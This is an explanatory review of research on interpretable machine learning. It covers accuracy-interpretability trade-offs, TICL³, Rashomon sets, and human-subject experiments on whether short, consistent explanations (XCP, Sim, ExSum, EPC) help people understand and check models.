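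Schneider and colleagues compared sets of models by measuring how large a range of possible compromises each set dominates. EAGGA's sets dominated a larger range than the combined results of four competitors on all 20 datasets. EAGGA also found a model that dominated the tuned XGBoost model in 40% of runs on average, and one that dominated a random forest in 81%.

Part of this lead arises because Schneider and colleagues tuned the competitors only for performance and counted every feature in an ordinary XGBoost model as one whose effect might change direction, even if it didn't. EAGGA also did better than a search that optimized all four goals by adjusting only XGBoost's usual settings, although that search won on some datasets with few features. Schneider and colleagues caution that a model with low values on all three shares can still be complex.

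### The cost of one explanation for everyone

The simplest way to make explanations agree is to use one linear formula for the whole dataset. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) used their TICL³ method to measure how much accuracy this loses.

TICL³ uses a tabular foundation model, a large network trained on many tables that can make predictions for a new one without further training. TICL³ first fits one sparse linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. To classify a new row, it finds the 400 training rows that the foundation model represents most similarly, and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on them. It then adds the two models' coefficients to get a formula for that row, which provides both the prediction and the explanation.

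On ten datasets, three versions gave these results:

| Version | Accuracy | Rows with a nonzero explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model only | 76.13% | 100% |
| Local models only | 90.18% | 68% |
| Shared model with local corrections | 89.90% | 100% |

Using one formula for everyone lowered accuracy by almost 14 percentage points. Some of that drop may occur because TICL³ numbers categories and treats the numbers as quantities, which can work badly in a single linear formula. The shared model did not make the local ones more accurate, but it gave every row an explanation. The local models alone often had coefficients of zero for every feature.

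The shared model did better than the full version on two automatic measures of explanation quality. On one of them, which measures how steadily the predicted probability falls as the most supportive features are removed one by one, it scored 0.61 against 0.53. Neighbourhood size had a similar effect. Using 30 similar rows instead of 400 raised accuracy by 1.3 points but lowered this score. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that such measures need to be read together with accuracy.

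TICL³ also shares a weakness with IDW and TRV, because its coefficients explain the final formula but not how the foundation model chose the similar rows. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with a coefficient of zero may still have influenced that choice. If the similar rows chosen for a homeowner are all homeowners, home ownership could be missing from the explanation for the same reason as before.

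### Is a trade-off unavoidable?

Two early papers on explaining black boxes took the view that accuracy and interpretability often conflict. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, wrote that complex models often achieve the best accuracy on large datasets, which creates a tension with interpretability. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, accepted that interpretable models are just as accurate in some applications, but thought that using only such models was often a severe limitation. Both papers argued for methods of explaining black boxes, which are most useful when no simpler model is adequate.

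In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful features. In one of her examples, a few if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

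Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, offer a reason why this might be common. They consider all the models in a class $F$ whose error $L$ is within a small margin $\theta$ of the best one, $f^*$:

$$\{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \theta \,\}$$

The Rashomon set is the set of models in a class that fit the data almost equally well. If simple models are spread throughout the class, so that every complex model has a simple one nearby, then a large enough Rashomon set is bound to contain a simple model. In experiments, different learning algorithms tended to perform similarly on datasets with large Rashomon sets. A researcher who sees several algorithms perform similarly therefore has some reason to look for a simpler model that does as well.

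This argument concerns only whether such models exist. It doesn't show that they are easy to find or that every dataset has a large Rashomon set. Benchmarks by Eisenberg and colleagues give an idea of the typical loss of accuracy. The table shows average accuracy for TabICLv2 (the foundation model behind TICL³), TICL³, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which mainly adds up one curve per feature, and logistic regression.

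| Benchmark | Datasets | TabICLv2 | TICL³ | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 87.7% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

Logistic regression is 6 to 11 points behind the foundation model, so a single linear formula is usually less accurate. The EBM is only 1 to 5 points behind. These averages don't refute Rudin, who claims only that simple models often match the accuracy of complex ones, and who assumes more careful preparation of each dataset than is possible in a benchmark of hundreds. But they make it risky to assume, without trying both, that a simple model will match the best black box on a new dataset.

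Some of the disagreement comes from the word "trade-off". Adding a restriction can't improve a model's best possible fit to the training data, though it may leave that fit unchanged. On new data, it can even improve accuracy by stopping the model from learning noise. The loss of accuracy also depends on the kind of simplicity. Leaving out most of the features reduced accuracy only a little in the ozone example, while requiring everyone to share one linear formula reduced it much more in the TICL³ experiments.

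Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a similar trade-off inside language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights, the numbers that connect one part of the network to another, to be zero. Circuit size corresponds to compactness here. A circuit is the smallest part of the network they could find that still performs a given task, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At a similar level of general performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. Making a model of a given size sparser shrank its circuits further but made it less capable, while making the model larger improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size. The sparse models also needed far more computation than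 ordinary models of similar ability.

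## Do people understand a model better when its explanations are short and alike?

XCP and Sim rest on two claims about people: that short explanations are easier to understand, and that explanations which vary a lot are confusing. To test either claim, a researcher has to decide what to count as understanding. Studies have measured at least five things:

- whether people can predict the model's output
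- whether they notice its mistakes
- whether they make better decisions with its help
- how much mental effort the explanation takes
- whether they feel that they understand or trust the model.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue that nobody can measure interpretability itself. Researchers can only change something, such as the number of features, and observe what people do. A change that helps with one task may make no difference to another, or make it harder.

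### Trust and the feeling of understanding

The last outcome on the list is the easiest to measure because it only requires a questionnaire. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) used a simulated loan approval game. Each participant worked with two models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%, and got one of four types of explanation. They then rated the system from 1 to 5.

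| Explanation | Trust | Quality of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 2.81 |
| Feature importances | 3.51 | 3.42 |
| More detail and context | 3.87 | 3.76 |
| Interactive, answers questions | 4.22 | 4.15 |

The list of feature importances is the closest of the four to the explanations that XCP scores. It did better than no explanation but worse than the two richer types. This may not count against compactness, because the types differ in more than length. An interactive explanation, for example, also lets people ask what would change the decision. Participants said that too much text or too many numbers tired and confused them, and they preferred concise reasons they could act on.

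The study had only 15 participants, about four for each type of explanation. Sunny says this is enough to detect medium-sized effects, but a comparison between separate groups would normally need well over a hundred people, so the ratings are weak evidence at best.

More worryingly, participants were more willing to accept the less accurate model, which was wrong about a third of the time, if they could follow its reasoning or challenge it. An explanation that raises trust in such a model may not help anyone understand it, so it is better to test what people can do.

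### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran such tests in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people in the United States estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. One group had no other help, while the other four also had a linear model that used either all eight facts or only two (the number of bathrooms and the square footage). Two of those four groups could see the model's coefficients, and for the other two it was a black box.

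The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all the typical apartments. Any difference in how people behaved when shown those apartments therefore came from how the experimenters presented the model, not from its accuracy.

Participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model mispriced them in a way that an attentive person could catch. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one.

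| Outcome | Result in the first experiment |
|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | Best with two visible features, worst with eight visible features |
| Following the model on typical apartments | No significant difference between two visible and eight hidden features |
| Estimating prices of typical apartments | Better with a model than without, but worst among the model groups with eight visible features |
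| Correcting the model on the three-bathroom apartment | Worse when the coefficients were visible |
| Confidence in the model | 0.25 points higher (out of 5) with two visible features than with eight hidden ones |

The first row supports the idea that people understand a model better when its explanations are short. People who saw a formula with two coefficients were clearly better at predicting what the model would do. Those who saw one with eight coefficients did worse than people who saw no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the analysis that produced this second result, but the result also appeared in their second experiment.

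The benefit did not extend to people's decisions. Their own estimates for typical apartments were less accurate than the model's, so following it more closely would have made them more accurate. People who saw the short formula said they were more confident in the model than those who saw the eight-feature black box, but their estimates differed just as much from its predictions. The experiment could reliably detect a difference of about $50,000 in how far people deviated from the model, so it may have missed a smaller one.

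The fourth row is the most surprising. The model's price for the three-bathroom apartment was too high, and people who could see how the model worked gave estimates closer to that price. For the other unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model estimated the price more accurately than those who had one.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices ten times lower, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The main results were the same, except that the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

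### Why seeing the formula made mistakes harder to spot

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned that there would be a model, and could then revise their estimates. This allowed Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues to measure how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ is the revised one and $m$ is the model's prediction. If someone first says $800,000, the model says $1,000,000 and the person revises the estimate to $900,000, the weight is 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the short formula and people who saw the eight-feature black box. But this time, people who saw a formula were no worse than the others at correcting the model's mistakes.

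One possible reason is that people who had to think about the apartment first had already noticed its odd layout. In the earlier experiments, the formula may have distracted participants from the layout. Guessing the model's prediction may also have made people's own estimates worse, because those who correctly worked out the model's inflated price then had that number in mind.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing and warned half of the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got no warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model, but the difference was not significant among those who were warned. All the models in this experiment used only two features, so even a very short formula was enough to distract people from the details of the apartment.

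These results suggest a narrower claim about XCP than the one Lomuscio and colleagues make. The two-feature model would have an XCP of at least 75% on these eight features, and people could predict its output better when they saw how it worked. But they did not make better decisions with it or get better at catching its mistakes.

The experiments compare two features with eight, so they don't show whether four would be better than six. Participants saw a formula they could apply to any apartment, whereas SHAP values describe one prediction and don't directly show how that prediction would change if a feature changed. Participants with the two-feature model could also see the six features it ignored, and may have found it too simple to take seriously. All the participants were lay people working on one task, and a loan officer who uses the same model every day might react differently.

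### Where the figure of 4.32 features comes from

Lomuscio and colleagues cite the claim that users lose interest after 4.32 features as a reason to focus on low limits in their second retraining method.

In the study they cite, 212 users of the music website Last.fm received artist recommendations, each with several kinds of reason. These included that people with similar taste liked the artist, that the user's friends did, that the artist resembled one the user already played, and that the artist was popular. The system could produce up to seven kinds of reason, and in the relevant task it showed 6.3 on average. Participants ranked the reasons from most to least persuasive and could leave out any they found uninteresting.

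The figure of 4.32 therefore counts kinds of reason, not features. A single reason could contain several facts, since the system grouped up to three similar users or artists in one sentence. The task also didn't test understanding, because nobody had to predict what the system would recommend next or work out why it had made a mistake. A person might leave out a clear reason because it was dull or unconvincing.

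Reasons of this kind also work differently from feature attributions. "Your friends like this band" can persuade someone on its own, and it is just as true without the other reasons. A reader who stops after four SHAP values, however, may miss a large part of the explanation. The figure is some evidence that people shopping for music have limited patience for reasons, but it doesn't justify limiting explanations of medical or financial decisions to four or five features.

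### When the features mean nothing to the reader

Counting the features in an explanation treats them all as equally easy to understand. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, give the example of a bank that rejects an applicant because their "income" and "character" were too low. Most people know what income is, but they may not know what the bank means by character or how it measured it. Yet an explanation that lists income and character gets the same XCP as one that lists income and debt.

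Rossberg and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure this difference. People rate how far they agree with statements about a feature, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). There are eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones, and they fall into two groups:

- Understanding and measurement covers whether people know what the feature represents and can interpret its values. One statement is "I know what this feature measures."
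- Feature-outcome relation covers whether the feature seems a sensible basis for the prediction. One statement is "I think that the feature is important for the outcome."

To develop the scale, Rossberg and colleagues first interviewed six experts, held two small focus groups and asked 89 people to comment on the wording. They then recruited 1,440 people, who each rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, including debt, total cholesterol, neoplasm stage and personality score. They used half of the participants to group the statements and the other half to check the grouping. The two groups of statements were related but distinct, correlating at 0.48 for numerical features and 0.71 for categorical ones in the second half of participants. People can therefore know what a feature is without seeing why a model would use it.

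In the housing experiments, the eight-feature model lowered its predicted price for each additional room, because the number of rooms overlapped with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The number of rooms is a familiar feature, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that its negative coefficient confused people or looked like an error.

The scale measures how well people think they understand a feature, which may differ from how well they actually understand it. For example, someone can be sure they know what a credit score measures and be wrong. The statistical checks show that people answer related statements consistently, but not that they can use the features they rate highly.

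One statement, "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome," also measures something other than understanding. A person who understands exactly how a bank uses postcodes may still think it unfair, which would lower their score. When a focus group participant suggested rating fairness, Rossberg and colleagues decided that it was separate from understanding, so it is odd that this statement remains.

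They propose using the ratings before training, so that the model relies more on features its users understand. A bank could also report the average rating of the features in each explanation alongside XCP. The ratings would have to come from the people who will read the explanations, because a cardiologist and a patient would rate cholesterol differently.

### When explanations match human annotations

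Another way to involve people is to compare explanations with judgments they have already made. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026) do this in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* for a score that is higher when an explanation identifies a small set of features the model needs.

To calculate the coefficient, we rank each input's features by relevance and run the model twice. The first time we blank out the $k$% least relevant features. The second time we keep those and blank out all the others. If $P$ is the model's accuracy on the intact data, and $P_{\text{top}}$ and $P_{\text{rest}}$ are its accuracies in the two runs, then

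$$\mathrm{EPC}(k) = \frac{k}{100}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{top}}(k) - P_{\text{rest}}(k)}{P}$$

Suppose a model is 90% accurate. With only its top 20% of features ($k = 80$), it is still 81% accurate, and with only the other 80% it drops to 45%. The coefficient is 0.8 × (0.81 − 0.45)/0.90, or 0.32. It would reach 0.8 if the top features preserved all of the accuracy and the rest preserved none. To get a single score, Oliva and Lago-Fernández repeat this for values of $k$ between 0 and 100, in steps of $\Delta k$, and measure how far the results fall short of that ideal:

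$$E = 1 - \frac{\Delta k}{50}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{k}{100} - \mathrm{EPC}(k)\right)$$

A perfect match with the ideal gives a score of 1. Methods can come closer to 1 when there are more possible outcomes, because a model with no useful information is then right by chance less often. With two equally common outcomes, it is right half the time. If a 91% accurate model falls to 50% as soon as it loses the relevant features, and not before, the score is (0.91 − 0.50)/0.91, or 0.45. With ten equally common digits and 97% accuracy, the same calculation gives 0.90. For networks with these accuracies, the best methods scored 0.50 on a loan dataset and 0.94 on digits, so much of the gap could come from the number of outcomes.

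Oliva and Lago-Fernández recommend comparing scores only between explanation methods for the same model. The score therefore can't replace XCP for testing whether a retrained model is easier to understand than the original.

Their first comparison with human judgments used a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For each word, they calculated how often it was among the five most relevant words in a review, minus how often it was among the five least relevant. They compared the results with AFINN, a list of English words that people have rated from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive).

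Integrated gradients had the highest score, 0.92, and the highest correlation with AFINN, 0.65. Gradient × input, a simpler method, had a score of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.61, and layer-wise relevance propagation had 0.79 and 0.58. The order is the same on both measures, but three methods are too few to establish a relationship. (They also tested a fourth, which is mathematically identical to gradient × input here.)

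Comparing explanations with human judgments of words can miss useful information about a model. For both integrated gradients and gradient × input, the most relevant word was "7", presumably because reviewers gave films seven out of ten. With integrated gradients, it was among the top five words every time it appeared. The results table gives it an AFINN value of zero, so it adds nothing to the agreement with human judgments. Yet knowing that the classifier uses the reviewer's rating would help anyone trying to understand it.

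The second comparison used 100 photographs in which people had drawn a box around the main object. Oliva and Lago-Fernández measured the share of each method's most relevant 1% of pixel values that fell inside the box. They calculated the score both by blurring the removed pixels and by setting them to zero.

| Method | Score with blurring | Score with zeros | Share inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
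| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| One-step integrated gradients | 0.68 | −0.05 | 0.79 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.47 | −0.02 | 0.71 |
| Gradient × input | 0.41 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

When pixels are blurred, the methods that score higher also tend to have more of their top pixels inside the box. When pixels are set to zero, Grad-CAM has the best score but the smallest share inside the box. Oliva and Lago-Fernández have a good reason to prefer blurring, since setting scattered pixels to zero creates artificial edges that disrupt the network. But the agreement with human annotations depends on whether pixels are blurred or set to zero.

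Their examples show that a box drawn by a person can be a poor guide to what the model uses. In a photograph of a parachutist, all of Grad-CAM's top pixels were in the blue sky outside the box. A person would think this explanation was wrong, but the network relies on the sky as a clue: given only those pixels, it was still 96% confident that the image showed a parachute. In a photograph of a building at sunset, 91% of Grad-CAM's top pixels were inside the box, but they showed the orange sky around the building, and the network's confidence fell to 4% when it was given only those pixels.

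The validation is human-centred only in that people had rated the words and drawn the boxes. Nobody looked at the explanations, so the study measures whether the explanations point to what people would expect, not whether people learn anything from them.

### Do similar explanations help?

None of the experiments above varied how much local explanations differ from a global one, so they don't directly test the idea behind Sim. Lomuscio and colleagues planned to measure whether streamlined models increase trust, adoption and transparency among real decision makers. Trust would be a weak test, because a good explanation can also raise trust in a bad model.

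The housing experiments include the limiting case, in which one visible formula explains the prediction for every apartment. In a pilot for the third experiment, people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's predictions than the other groups did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had memorized the rule of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot and were applying it themselves.

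This partly supports agreement as a measure, because it suggests that people apply what they learn from one explanation to the next case. But the eight-feature formula was also the same for every case, and people who saw it were the worst at predicting what the model would do. A shared explanation evidently has to be short enough to remember. Carrying over a rule is also a disadvantage when the rule is wrong, as it was for the apartment with three bathrooms.

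Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, also consider explanations easier to understand if they change gradually from one input to another rather than erratically. They add that a correct explanation sometimes has to change abruptly, for example when the first question in a decision tree separates two similar inputs. This is an argument, not an experimental result.

A direct test could use the earlier example of a bank, with a model that uses income to judge homeowners and savings to judge renters. One group of participants would see explanations from this model, and another would see explanations from a model that uses the same two features for everyone. Both groups would predict decisions for new applicants. A third group would do the same after seeing the first model's explanations and being told that home ownership determines which feature counts. If this group did as well as the second,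 the first group's difficulty would come from not knowing that rule rather than from the variety of the explanations.

### Testing a general claim against many explanations

People who read a few local explanations usually draw general conclusions from them. Zhou and colleagues developed ExSum, short for explanation summary, to check such conclusions. The user writes down a rule that says which features it applies to and what range their attributions should fall in. ExSum then measures three properties of the rule:

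- Coverage is the share of all features in the data that the rule applies to.
- Validity is the share of those features whose attributions fall within the predicted range.
- Sharpness is, roughly, the probability that a randomly chosen attribution would fall outside the range. A rule that allows almost any value is nearly always right, but it has a low sharpness.

They applied it to a network that classifies film reviews, with each word as a feature. In one review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48 and "for" had −0.02. A reader who concluded from these values that the network relies on strongly positive words and ignores words like "for" and "the" would often be wrong. Words more positive than "memorable" make up 1.6% of words, and only 3.1% of them have SHAP values of at least 0.48. A range that holds for 90% of them has to run from −0.01 to 1, which shows little more than that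 positive words rarely count against a review. Common words such as "the" fit the conclusion somewhat better, but 36% of them have values outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05.

Reading more explanations had limited benefit. Zhou and colleagues simulated several ways of generalizing from 1, 10 or 30 reviews. With ten reviews, only one of the resulting rules had a validity above 80%. Recording a separate range for every word in 30 reviews gave better results, but it produced more than 500 rules, too many to remember.

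They then spent about three hours writing nine rules by hand, using 300 reviews. On new reviews, these rules covered every word and had a validity of 89%. But the rules' ranges were so wide that random attributions would have fallen within them about 74% of the time, so even careful users with good tools gained only a rough understanding of the explanations.

Sim fits into this framework if we read the global list as a set of rules. For every applicant, the rules predict an attribution above the threshold for each feature on the list and below it for every other feature. The rules cover everything, and their validity equals the average Sim, which was 0.8 in the earlier example with applicants A, B and C.

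Sim does not include sharpness, but we can calculate it for those applicants. Six of their 15 attributions are above the threshold and nine are below. A random attribution would therefore satisfy the rule with probability 0.4 for each of the three features on the list and 0.6 for each of the other two. The average is 0.48, so the global list is right 80% of the time, compared with 48% by chance. Reporting both numbers would make readers less likely to mistake a high Sim for a good understanding.

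ExSum rules can also include conditions, which Sim can't. A user could write that income matters for homeowners and savings for renters, and check each claim separately. Explanations that vary for a clear reason would then count as understandable.

Zhou and colleagues wrote their rules themselves and did not test other people. But a bank could ask its loan officers to write down what they believe about a model after reading its explanations, and use ExSum to score their answers. This would show whether the officers understood the explanations, but they could still misunderstand the model. For example, if SHAP gives credit to a feature that the model ignores for renters, an officer who understands the explanations perfectly will still be wrong about how the model treats renters. Asking the officers to predict the model's decisions for new applicants, as in the housing experiments, would reveal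 such errors.
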